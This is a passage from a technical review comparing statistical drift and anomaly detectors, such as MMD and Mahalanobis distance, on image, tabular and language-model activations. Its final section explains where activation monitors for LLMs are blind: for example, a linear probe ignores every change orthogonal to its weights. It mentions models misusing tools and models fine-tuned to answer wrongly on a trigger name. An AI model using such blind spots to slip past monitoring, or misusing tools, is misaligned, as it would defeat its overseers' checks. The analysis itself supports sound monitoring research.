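The sample sizes in the first three rows differ because Tan and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computation, and feature-by-feature tests need little of it. The feature-by-feature test failed even though it had nearly nine times as much data as the others. The last three rows come from a second experiment with equal sample sizes. A miss rate of 95 percent means the test raised an alarm 5 percent of the time, which was its intended false-alarm rate.

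When the means moved instead, the feature-by-feature test with 87,900 vectors caught every shift, even when each mean moved by only 0.01. Batched MMD, with 10,000 vectors, missed 96 percent of shifts of 0.01 and 1 percent of shifts of 0.04. The extra data explains only part of this advantage. With 5,000 vectors each, the feature-by-feature test missed 48 percent of shifts of 0.02, and batched MMD missed 88 percent. For shifts of 0.03, the feature-by-feature test missed 13 percent and batched MMD missed 52 percent.

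The correlation shifts were much larger than the mean shifts when measured by KL divergence. Moving all 100 means by 0.04 gives a divergence of 0.08, while a correlation of 0.05 between every pair of features gives about 1.65. So the feature-by-feature test detected the smaller change every time and missed one about twenty times as large.

According to the paper, every feature in the correlation experiments had a mean of 1 in the current data and 0 in the reference. This must be a misprint, because with 87,900 vectors, a shift of one standard deviation in every mean would have set off the feature-by-feature test every time. The description of the variance experiments seems to contain the same misprint.

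Joint tests can also miss most correlation shifts. A batched version of the full Wasserstein distance missed 90 to 95 percent of the correlation shifts. The ordinary permutation version of MMD missed 86 to 92 percent, but the budget limited it to 100 vectors. That limit is unfairly low, because Tan and colleagues assumed that the program would recompute every similarity after every shuffle. If the program had stored the similarities in a matrix, the same budget would have covered about 700 vectors.

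With 100 features and a correlation of 0.05, MMD at the default Gaussian width should need roughly 1,100 vectors in each sample, compared with 440,000 in Example B. For a given total change in the covariance matrix, the required sample size grows as the number of features to the power 1.5. Success with 100 features is therefore weak evidence that the same test would work on a full residual stream.

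### When feature-by-feature tests keep up

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Failing Loudly*. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that many separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. With 1,000 test images and raw pixels, the separate tests detected 54 percent of shifts and MMD detected 55 percent. The figures were the same when they used principal components to compress each image to 32 numbers. When they used an untrained neural network for the compression, the separate tests detected 56 percent and MMD detected 61 percent. On the output probabilities of an image classifier, MMD detected 50 percent and the separate tests detected 70 percent, the best result for any method at that sample size.

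The shifts they simulated explain much of this. They added noise to the images, rotated, moved or enlarged them, removed examples of one class, or made small adversarial changes to fool a classifier. Some shifts combined several of these. Noise widens the histogram of a pixel, and rotation changes which pixels are usually dark. Removing the zeros from a set of digits lowers the average probability a classifier gives to "zero". None of the experiments held the marginals fixed and changed only the dependence, so the results don't contradict Hinder and colleagues or Tan and colleagues.

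Pullu and colleagues repeated the experiment on raw pixels and obtained similar overall rates. Their breakdown by type of shift, again with 1,000 images, shows larger differences. When one class was missing, MMD detected 60 percent of the shifts in handwritten digits and 27 percent in color photographs, while the feature-by-feature tests detected at most 27 percent in the digits and 13 percent in the photographs. When noise affected every image, the feature-by-feature tests did better, typically detecting the shift with as few as 50 images, whereas MMD needed 1,000. When the photographs were changed adversarially, MMD detected 7 percent of the shifts and the feature-by-feature tests detected 0 percent.

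A later comparison used activations from a larger network. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* applied both kinds of test to the late-layer activations and the output probabilities of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. These are the AUROC values for three window sizes:

| Test and data | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature by feature, activations | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
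| MMD, activations | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Feature by feature, output probabilities | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MMD, output probabilities | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

On activations, MMD did better than the feature-by-feature tests with small windows and slightly worse with large ones. It was at a disadvantage because its computational demands limited it to 1,000 reference images, while the feature-by-feature tests used 49,000. The shifts again included noise, rotation, zoom and unfamiliar images, which change the marginals substantially. For shifts like these, the choice of representation matters at least as much as the choice of test. Training makes a classifier's output probabilities sensitive to image content, so a change in the images often shows up in individual probabilities.

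### A benchmark with 137.5 million rows

In their main benchmark, from October 2026, Pullu and colleagues tested MMD at a much larger scale. They used a table from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online shop. The monitored vector had only 11 entries, none of them activations. Ten were columns of the table, such as identifiers, collection size and measures of similarity between products. The eleventh was an artificial label that the researchers created so they could control the drift.

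The label initially recorded whether a collection had any visual similarity to its starting product. During the drift, it depended increasingly on textual similarity instead, while the other ten columns did not change. The share of positive labels is 22 percent under the first rule and 45 percent under the second, so the drift changed the label's marginal distribution as well as the dependence between columns.

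The researchers divided the data into 50 consecutive blocks, introduced drift partway through, and compared each block with a fixed reference. These are the averages over four patterns of strong drift:

| Test | Drifted blocks detected | False alarms on other blocks | Correlation with true drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random Fourier features | 80.4% | 3.2% | 0.94 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | about 10% | 0.82 |

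The feature-by-feature test raised an alarm on every block, with or without drift. Two of the columns were identifiers with about 5.9 million and 183,000 distinct values. The test compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each block, which contained different ranges of identifiers. This produced a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of about 0.20 whether or not drift had occurred, while the real change in the label produced a gap of about 0.06. These alarms therefore don't show what marginal tests miss. Dropping the identifiers or sampling both sides in the same way might have fixed the problem. Pullu and colleagues recommend both safeguards but didn't test either.

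Exact MMD failed in almost the same way, with false alarms on 98.4 percent of blocks without drift. It used subsamples of 3,000 rows, and the researchers suspect that the kernel width varied too much between blocks. Separate tests on random projections raised an alarm on every block. The version of MMD that succeeded compared whole blocks of about 2.75 million rows with 100,000 reference rows. It was also the only test whose threshold the researchers set using blocks without drift, and they reused some of those blocks to measure its false-alarm rate. The benchmark therefore compares complete monitoring setups, including sampling and thresholds, more than test statistics.

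Even the successful tests failed when the drift changed less than 0.6 percent of the labels overall. MMD with random Fourier features detected no drifted blocks, and the sliced distance raised alarms about as often with drift as without it. Each scenario ran only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Pullu and colleagues also tested 20 artificial streams that bear more directly on dependence, because the distribution of the inputs stays fixed while their relationship to a class label changes. The tests receive the label as an extra column. In two of the five families of streams, SINE and MIXED, the feature-by-feature test detected no changes, while MMD and the sliced distance detected all of them. The researchers caution that the joint tests might have responded to a change in the share of each class, a change in dependence, or both. However, the feature-by-feature test also examined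 the class column, and its p-values on SINE stayed near 1. The class shares probably changed very little there, which would make dependence the likely explanation.

### Harmless changes of context

The tests flagged one block in the Trendyol table before the artificial drift began. Its collections were 19 percent larger than average and its similarity scores were 11 to 13 percent lower, probably because the block contained an unusual group of products. The alarm was correct because the distribution was different, but nothing had gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar case in photographs of objects from two ranges of angles. Their tests detected a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles.

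Ordinary changes in the mix of inputs also alter correlations. Suppose two features are independent with variance 1 within each kind of text, but both have a mean of −1 on prose and +1 on code. Their correlation is 0.5 in a reference sample with equal amounts of each and 0 in a batch that contains only code. The network handles code exactly as before, but any good joint test will eventually raise an alarm.

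*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) presents a test for this situation. Engineers specify a context that may change freely, such as the time of day, and the test checks whether vectors with the same context have the same distribution in both samples. In the paper's example, a batch of night-time photographs may contain only wolves and owls, but a daytime batch shouldn't contain any owls.

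The test sets aside some of the current contexts, by default about a quarter. For each of these, it computes a weighted MMD that gives substantial weight only to vectors with similar contexts, and it averages the results. The test therefore compares a batch of code mainly with the code in the reference sample.

Ordinary shuffling would set the wrong threshold. If the current batch is all code, shuffling moves prose into it, and the original split looks unusual even though the network hasn't changed. Cobb and Van Looveren instead train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that a vector belongs to the current sample. They then use those probabilities to reassign vectors at random to the two samples. Each artificial split has roughly the same mix of contexts as the real one, so a change in the mix alone doesn't cause an alarm.

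In their simulations, even a slight narrowing of the context made ordinary two-sample tests raise far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test kept its false-alarm rate at the intended level. They also tried the context-aware test on image embeddings with 128 features, using the classifier's predictions across six broad categories as the context. Its false-alarm rate remained correct when the new images came from only some of the categories. It was more powerful than ordinary MMD when the content of one or two categories changed, and about equally powerful when three or more changed.

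The engineers have to choose the context carefully, because the test ignores any change that the context can explain. If they used a model's own predictions as the context, a fault that made one prediction more common could look like a harmless change in the mix of contexts. The test also needs reference data for every context in the current sample. For example, it can't assess a batch of code if the reference contains no code.

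*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) treats this last case as a separate kind of alarm. Its monitor trains one classifier to tell old data from new using the inputs alone, and another using the inputs together with their correct labels. If the labels improve the classification, the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, and the model needs retraining. If only the inputs differ, the model may not need retraining. If the inputs barely overlap, the monitor reports that the two samples are "incomparable". In tests on four kinds of artificial stream, the monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent. It needs correct labels to detect a changed relationship, and the alarm came 1,000 samples late when the labels did.

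## Scoring a single input against the normal correlations between features

Batch tests estimate how the features vary together in the current sample. A monitor that scores inputs one at a time can't do that, because correlations can't be estimated from a single vector. It can only check how well the vector fits the correlations in the reference sample, which the Mahalanobis distance measures.

### Whitening, then ordinary distance

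Ordinary distance from the mean treats every direction alike. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same displacement can be routine in one direction and unheard of in another. Whitening, the first step in the search for the largest eigenvalue, removes this difference for single inputs too. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the reference sample, and λᵢ its variance along the eigenvector uᵢ. To score a vector x:

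1. Subtract the mean, μ.
2. Project the result onto each eigenvector, which gives the coordinates yᵢ.
3. Divide each yᵢ by √λᵢ.

The ordinary squared distance of the whitened vector from the origin is

D² = sum over i of yᵢ²/λᵢ = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

and D is the Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The eigenvectors of their covariance matrix lie along the two diagonals, with variance 1.9 along (1, 1), where the features move together, and 0.1 along (1, −1), where they move apart. At both (2, 2) and (2, −2), each feature is 2 standard deviations from its mean, so a box monitor with one range per feature treats the points the same. Both points are also √8 from the mean in ordinary distance. But the squared Mahalanobis distance D² is 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2 for the first point and 8/0.1 = 80 for the second, so the distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. If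 the features are Gaussian, about 12 percent of normal inputs lie at least as far out as (2, 2) by this measure, compared with about four in a billion billion for (2, −2).

### Why directions with little variance matter

A strong correlation between features means that some direction has little variance. If two features rise and fall together, their difference hardly changes. An input that breaks this pattern moves along the low-variance direction, and because the score divides by the variance λ in that direction, even a modest movement gets a large score. In the example, the low-variance diagonal contributes 95 percent of the average score for a displacement of fixed length in a random direction.

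In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to detect abnormal inputs to image classifiers. Their method computes a separate mean for each class but a single covariance matrix for all classes, and scores an input by its squared distance from the nearest class mean. The method worked very well, which was puzzling because the classes clearly don't share one covariance matrix.

In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) split the sum for D² into groups of directions to find out why the method works. They used a network with 512 late-layer features, trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. The abnormal inputs were photographs of house numbers.

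| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis, the 9 directions with the most variance | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis, the other 503 directions | 0.94 |
| Ordinary distance from the mean | 0.89 |

Leaving the nine leading directions out of the distance did not make detection worse, even though they contain about 70 percent of the variance. A classifier that used only these nine principal components was 94.1 percent accurate, the same as with all 512, while one that used the other 503 was only 20.5 percent accurate. So the distance was detecting house numbers with information that the network barely used for classification.

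That suggested combining the Mahalanobis score with ODIN, a detector based on the network's output probabilities. In one test on a kind of abnormal image that Kamoi and Kobayashi had not used for tuning, their simplified Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.74, ODIN reached 0.68, and the two combined reached 0.86.

More recent evidence comes from medical images. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector and then tries to rebuild it, on the normal activations of a general-purpose vision model. The residual is the part of a vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Scoring inputs by the residual's length, the usual method, gave an average AUROC of 0.82 over five tests. Scoring the same residuals by Mahalanobis distance raised the average to 0.86. On skin lesions, the hardest test, the AUROC rose from 0.51, about chance,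 to 0.59.

They also measured which directions held the abnormal signal. More than 90 percent of the variance of normal residuals lay in fewer than a third of the directions. For each direction, they divided the mean squared residual of abnormal inputs by that of normal ones. This ratio was on average 1.64 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the others. But the measurement comes from an easy case, in a group of tests where the plain length of the residual already had an AUROC above 0.99, so it doesn't show where the signal lies in harder cases such as the skin lesions.

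### Normal ranges for products of features

A monitor can also check correlations by storing the normal range of the product of each pair of features, which avoids inverting a matrix. In the two-feature example, this product would range from about −0.6 to 14 over 10,000 normal inputs. The product is 4 at (2, 2) and −4 at (2, −2), so only the second point is outside the range.

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, built a detector of this kind for image networks, which compute each feature, or channel, at many positions in the image. For each pair of channels, the detector multiplies the two activations at each position and adds up the products. The Gram matrix is the table of these sums. Because one image has many positions, the matrix measures which channels are active together within a single input.

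The detector also computes higher-order versions. It raises every activation to a power p, from 1 to 10, before multiplying, then takes the p-th root of the sum. High powers give more weight to the strongest activations, and they detected abnormal images better than low powers did. For each class the network can predict, the detector stores the minimum and maximum of every entry over the training images. Each entry for a new image scores 0 if it is inside the range for the image's predicted class. Otherwise, it scores the distance past the limit it crossed, as a fraction of that limit. The detector adds up the scores in each layer, divides each total by that layer's average on held-out normal images, and sums the results across layers.

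Sastry and Oore compared this with Lee's Mahalanobis method in 24 combinations of network, training data and abnormal data. The Gram detector was best in 15 and about level with the best in 6. These are some of the results for one type of network, as the percentage of abnormal images detected when each method accepts 95 percent of normal ones:

| Training images | Abnormal images | Gram matrices | Mahalanobis |
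|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.6 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | TinyImageNet (other photographs) | 94.8 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 80.8 | 91.9 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 85.8 | 98.4 |

The comparison gave the Mahalanobis method an advantage because, unlike the Gram detector, it was tuned on samples of the abnormal images. But the researchers acknowledge that the Gram detector performs poorly when the abnormal images resemble the normal ones, as when a network trained on CIFAR-10 receives images from CIFAR-100.

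It is also unclear how much of the method's success comes from individual pairs of channels. The reported results use only the sum of each row of the matrix, which saves time and memory. For p = 1, a row sum is one channel's product with the total of all channels, so opposite changes in two pairs can cancel out. The researchers say that storing every entry separately changed the results by less than half a percentage point. They also tested the diagonal, which contains no products of different channels, and the off-diagonal entries separately. The complete matrix was generally the most reliable.

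### The case against a full covariance matrix

Errors in the estimated covariance matrix distort the whitening, as they do in the largest-eigenvalue test. For 4,096 features, the matrix has over eight million distinct entries. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and engineers estimate the matrix from 10,000 vectors, the estimated eigenvalues will range from about 0.13 to 2.7. The score will then weight some directions about 20 times as heavily as others because of estimation error alone.

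The same errors can make the threshold too low. If the features are Gaussian, the 10,000 reference vectors will average a D² of 4,096 when scored against their own covariance matrix, while new vectors from the same distribution will average about 6,900. A threshold set on the reference vectors would therefore flag practically every normal input. Even with 100,000 reference vectors, it would flag about 60 percent of normal inputs instead of the intended 5 percent. Setting the threshold on separate normal data fixes the false-alarm rate, but the weights remain noisy.

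Even when the matrix is known perfectly, D² can miss an anomaly confined to a few features. Suppose the 4,096 features consist of 2,048 independent pairs, each with correlation 0.9, and an input has the values (2, −2) in one pair but is otherwise normal. That pair adds 80 to D², where a normal pair adds 2 on average, but D² has a standard deviation of about 90 across normal inputs. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the monitor would detect this input only about 22 percent of the time. Computing a separate distance for each pair and using the largest would detect it almost every time, but the engineers would need to know which features belonged together.

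*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case of this problem. Researchers call abnormal inputs "far" if they are very different from the normal ones, such as house numbers among photographs of animals, and "near" if they are similar, such as photographs of new classes of objects. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 are near. The distances of the CIFAR-10 images differed from those of normal images in the 120 directions with the most variance, but hardly at all in the rest, which still added noise to the total. The AUROC was only 0.75.

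A simulation in the same paper shows the cause. It uses 1,024 independent features, and abnormal inputs differ from normal ones in only one, by 8 standard deviations, so that feature alone separates the two groups perfectly. The shift adds 64 to D², but the difference between two random inputs' scores has a standard deviation of about 66. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.83, which is what the simulation found.

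### Relative distance and diagonal models

Ren and colleagues propose the relative Mahalanobis distance as a fix. It is the squared distance from the nearest class mean minus the squared distance from the overall mean, where the second distance uses the covariance matrix of all the data, ignoring classes. In directions that don't distinguish the classes, the two covariance matrices match, so the contributions to the two distances cancel. This raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR task, and from 0.75 to 0.92 on a task that uses a pre-trained language model to detect requests outside a chatbot's known categories. After the model was fine-tuned on the normal categories, the ordinary distance reached 0.98 on the chatbot task and the relative distance no longer helped.

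This fix has a serious drawback for monitoring correlations. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 in every class and their means don't differ between classes, both calculations give the point (2, −2) a squared distance of 80, so its relative distance is 0.

A simpler response is to ignore the correlations and use a diagonal covariance matrix, which contains only the variances. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared several options within one statistical model, which estimates the probability that an input belongs to a class not in the training data. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they used 768 features. These are the AUROC values:

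| Covariance | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full matrix shared by all classes | 0.793 | 0.927 | 0.898 | 0.924 |
| A full matrix for each class | 0.707 | 0.863 | 0.906 | 0.935 |
| A diagonal matrix for each class | 0.806 | 0.909 | 0.891 | 0.909 |
| Diagonal, with a common scale factor for each class | 0.810 | 0.907 | 0.883 | 0.907 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.898 | 0.924 |

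On ImageNet, using a full covariance matrix for each class requires a total of about 295 million variances and covariances, compared with 768,000 variances for the diagonal model. The full model overfitted, even though it pulled the estimates for different classes towards each other. It performed best when there were only ten classes. On ImageNet, the diagonal models did best on near images, but other models did better on far ones.

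The diagonal models' higher scores are weaker evidence for checking features separately than they seem. Before fitting the models, Linderman and colleagues whitened the features with the full covariance matrix and rotated them so that the average within-class covariance became diagonal. The diagonal models therefore already accounted for the correlations that the classes share, and left out only how each class's correlations differ from the average. On the raw features, the two diagonal models scored 0.792 and 0.795 on near images, slightly below the relative distance at 0.800.

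Text classification provides a cleaner comparison. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) ran tests on chatbot requests, using 768 features from a language model and very few examples per category. Their diagonal version used the features unchanged. The last column is for a full covariance matrix with shrinkage.

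| Dataset | Vectors for the covariance | Full | Diagonal | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad categories | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

With few vectors, the full matrix is much worse than the diagonal one, and with 1,500 it is slightly better. The features themselves were not at fault. When Talur and colleagues kept the network trained on five examples per category but estimated the covariance from 30,000 vectors, the AUROC on ROSTD rose from 0.85 to 0.99. (The 30,000 vectors wouldn't be available in the situation they were studying.)

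Still, the diagonal model never scored more than 0.005 below shrinkage. Modeling the correlations helped very little in these tests, probably because requests in a new category also shift many individual features. The tests don't include an input that is abnormal only in its combination of values.

### Shrinkage, normalisation and outliers

Shrinkage is the simplest repair for a noisy estimate. The version that Talur and colleagues used replaces Σ with

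(1 − α)Σ + α × (average variance) × I,

where I is the identity matrix and α is 0.1. No eigenvalue can then fall below a tenth of the average variance. Without shrinkage, 60 vectors leave at least 709 of the 768 directions with an estimated variance of 0, so the matrix has no inverse. The standard substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives those directions no weight at all, which is the opposite of what a monitor needs. Shrinkage gives them a high but finite weight.

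Shrinkage also weakens the signal from real correlations. In the two-feature example, the eigenvalues change from 1.9 and 0.1 to 1.81 and 0.19. The distance of (2, −2) falls from 8.9 to 6.5, while that of (2, 2) stays at about 2.1. The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, and it performed almost identically in the text tests.

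Feature normalisation addresses a different problem. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many image networks the lengths of activation vectors vary far more than a Gaussian model allows. Short vectors got low anomaly scores and long vectors got high ones, whether or not the input was normal. Plain black or single-colour images often passed as normal because they barely activated the network.

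Their fix divides every vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the score. They tested it on 44 ImageNet models with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of normal images. The average share of abnormal images that the detector missed fell from 42.5 to 34.9 percent. One model had failed 10 of 17 tests with artificial noise images, and after normalisation it failed none. Only three models didn't improve, and in two of them the vector lengths already roughly matched what a Gaussian model predicts. However, the monitor can no longer detect an input that is unusual only in its overall level of activation.

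Outliers in the reference sample also inflate the variance in the directions where they lie. If 1 percent of the reference vectors in the two-feature example were at (2, −2) or its mirror image, the variance along that diagonal would rise from 0.1 to 0.18, and the distance of a new input at (2, −2) would drop from 8.9 to 6.7. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the covariance matrix separately for each new input. The method reduces the variance in the input's direction, but only within the low-variance part of the space, to preserve the main structure of the normal data. Guo, Wang and colleagues report that it beat existing detectors in most of their tests.

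### Whether to keep the low-variance directions

The most drastic fix is to drop the low-variance directions. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, argue that a large pre-trained model has many features that a particular task doesn't use. These produce eigenvalues close to 0, and dividing by them magnifies noise. Their method keeps only the leading directions that together account for 95 or 99 percent of the variance, depending on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. It beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and ordinary distance in 22 of 24 comparisons on three image models. The AUROC gains over the full Mahalanobis distance were 0.02 to 0.08 on ImageNet, but about 0.01 or less on the other datasets.

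This seems to contradict Di Salvo and colleagues, who found the strongest signal in the low-variance directions. Both papers report gains on MIDOG, a collection of microscope images of tumour cells. Part of the disagreement comes from what they compared. Di Salvo and colleagues mainly showed that weighting directions by their variance is better than not weighting them. Bolluyt and Comaniciu's results are consistent with this, since the full Mahalanobis distance beat ordinary distance in nearly all of their tests. The two papers also use different cutoffs. Di Salvo and colleagues count the directions with the last 10 percent of the variance as low, whereas Bolluyt and Comaniciu discard only the last 1 or 5 percent.

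Di Salvo and colleagues' results on normalisation also differ from those of Müller and Hein. Their residual score got worse when they took the features after the vision model's final normalisation layer instead of before it. They suggest that this layer flattens the differences in variance that the score depends on. Normalisation in this layer is similar but not identical to dividing by length, so the two findings can both be right.

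The rest of the disagreement is about which inputs count as abnormal. Suppose a score adds up the squared values in m whitened directions, and abnormal inputs raise each by an average of e. Adding another direction increases the total signal but also the noise, which grows as √m. The extra direction therefore helps only if abnormal inputs raise its squared value by more than about e/2. The direction's variance doesn't matter by itself. House numbers apparently differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in most of the 503 low-variance directions, so keeping those directions helps. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs are similar in most directions, and for this pair Ren and colleagues found that removing the leading directions lowered the AUROC. Using only the 76 leading directions gave 0.80, while using all directions gave 0.75.

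The case for shrinking or dropping the smallest eigenvalues also depends on whether the engineers have enough reference vectors to tell a direction that truly has little variance from one that only appears to. If there are several times more features than vectors, these eigenvalues are mostly an accident of the sample, so shrinking or dropping them makes sense. There is much less reason to do either with a hundred times more vectors than features.

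Dropping directions risks missing coordinated shifts. In the two-feature example, the diagonal along which the features move together contains exactly 95 percent of the variance. Bolluyt and Comaniciu's rule would keep that diagonal and discard the other, giving the point (2, −2) a distance of 0, the most normal score possible. A monitor could instead use both sets of directions by computing one score for the high-variance directions and another for the low-variance ones, each with its own threshold. Kamoi and Kobayashi's gain from adding ODIN suggests that the two kinds of information complement each other.

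### Dependence that a covariance matrix leaves out

A covariance matrix records only how features vary in pairs. Suppose two features are independent fair coin flips, scored +1 or −1, and a third is always their product. All eight combinations of values have the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean, √3, including the four that never occur. Checking products of two features against their normal ranges doesn't help either, because every such product is +1 in some normal inputs and −1 in others. The monitor would need to check products of three features.

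A single mean and covariance matrix also misrepresent data that form several clusters. Suppose a feature is always close to −3 or +3, with a variance of 0.1 around each value. Its overall mean is 0 and its variance is 9.1. A value of 0 never occurs in normal operation, yet its distance from the overall mean is 0, while normal inputs are about 1 standard deviation away. The value 0 is 9.5 standard deviations from the center of either cluster when measured with that cluster's own variance.

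Using a separate mean for each class instead of a single mean can matter a great deal on real data. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.75 with class means and 0.53, barely better than guessing, with a single mean. Kamoi and Kobayashi had found no such loss with images of house numbers, where both versions scored 0.94. Inputs far from the training data lie outside all the class clusters, but nearer inputs can lie between clusters, where a single mean can miss them.

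Giving each cluster its own mean still leaves the correlations pooled. If two features have a correlation of +0.9 in one cluster and −0.9 in another of the same size, the shared covariance matrix shows no correlation. An input from the first cluster with the values 2 and −2 relative to that cluster's mean then scores the same as one with 2 and 2. Only a separate covariance matrix for each cluster would distinguish these inputs, and each matrix needs enough reference vectors of its own. An image classifier comes with a list of classes to use as clusters, but for a language model's activations, the engineers would first have to decide what the clusters are.

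## Evidence from language-model monitors

Most drift monitoring for language models checks one metric at a time. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), industry tools have settled on Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests for continuous metrics and the population stability index for discrete ones. Activation monitors are more varied, but the two most common kinds also leave out most of the joint distribution.

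### One probe, one direction

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·z + b),

where z is the activation vector, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The activations affect the score only through w·z, their slice along w. If they change by a vector δ at right angles to w, then w·(z + δ) = w·z, and the score stays exactly the same however long δ is. With 4,096 features, these invisible changes fill 4,095 dimensions.

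Some probes use only a few features. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) trains one probe for each kind of tool misuse, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Neurons with zero weight still have some indirect influence, because the probe divides each neuron's value by the size of the whole layer's output. If a probe gave equal weight to 20 features, the variance of its score would rise by 1.9 percent in Example B, where every pair of features acquires a correlation of 0.001. The variance along the direction that weights all 4,096 features equally rises fivefold in the same example.

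Designers often want this insensitivity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". Probes were trained on Alice's prompts to recognize correct answers, then applied to Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. The probe's answers mostly stayed the same when the model's changed, which is useful for recovering the model's latent knowledge. But an operator couldn't rely on this probe to detect that the model had started to give wrong answers.

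To detect the switch itself, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and listed the outputs for each question, one number per layer. They measured the Mahalanobis distance of each list from the lists for Alice's easy questions. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. For a model with 32 layers, the covariance matrix has only 528 distinct entries, which are easy to estimate.

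### Firing rates and co-firing

Monitors based on sparse autoencoders usually track each unit separately. *From Weights to Features* (2026) defines drift during fine-tuning as the average size of the change in each unit's value. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a baseline that averages the activations over 115 neutral prompts and then encodes the average into 256 sparse features. Averaging before encoding removes all information about how the activations vary from prompt to prompt, including each feature's histogram.

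*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares whole sparse vectors, though only in image classifiers. Its method scores each image by the cosine similarity between the image's sparse vector and the average vector for its predicted class. On one network, the method detected unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. On a second network, its lead was smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893.

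This score can still rate an abnormal combination of activations as more normal than the normal ones. Suppose half the normal images in a class activate only unit 1, and the other half activate only unit 2, always with strength 1. The average vector is (0.5, 0.5), so every normal image has a cosine of 0.71 with it. An image that activates both units with strength 1, which no normal image does, has a cosine of 1, the most normal score possible.

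Co-firing statistics would reveal the change. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses the phi coefficient to measure how strongly the units of a sparse autoencoder tend to fire together. If units i and j fire on Nᵢ and Nⱼ of n tokens, and both fire on Nᵢⱼ of them, then

φ = (n × Nᵢⱼ − Nᵢ × Nⱼ) / √(Nᵢ(n − Nᵢ) × Nⱼ(n − Nⱼ)).

φ is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. For two units that each fire on 5 percent of tokens, φ is 1 if they always fire together, 0 if they are independent and −0.053 if they never fire together. A change in firing rates alone can change φ, although Levinson states that it doesn't. If two units that never fire together both doubled their rates to 10 percent, φ would fall from −0.053 to −0.11.

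The number of pairs is a bigger problem. Levinson's autoencoder has 20,480 units and therefore about 210 million pairs. On average 64 units fire per token, so a typical unit fires on 0.3 percent of tokens, and two independent units fire together on about one token in 100,000. In a batch of 100,000 tokens, with independent tokens and known reference rates, a pair would have to fire together 13 times to pass a Bonferroni threshold for all pairs. That is only 4 percent of the times each unit fires, so a new association is fairly easy to detect. Detecting that two previously independent units had stopped firing together entirely would take about 2.3 million tokens, because a smaller batch would contain too few expected coincidences for their absence to be significant.

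Nobody seems to have tested co-firing statistics as a drift monitor. The nearest evidence comes from a different problem, predicting what else will change when researchers artificially activate a unit. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) found that, in four language models, predictors that included co-activation did better than firing frequency alone. Those predictors also included other information, such as the units' directions, so the improvement can't be attributed to co-activation alone.

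*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes one production monitor that does model dependence between its features, for a service with hundreds of millions of users. But its features are structured descriptions of the text rather than activations, and it uses the dependence model to generate synthetic queries.

### The "quirky" models

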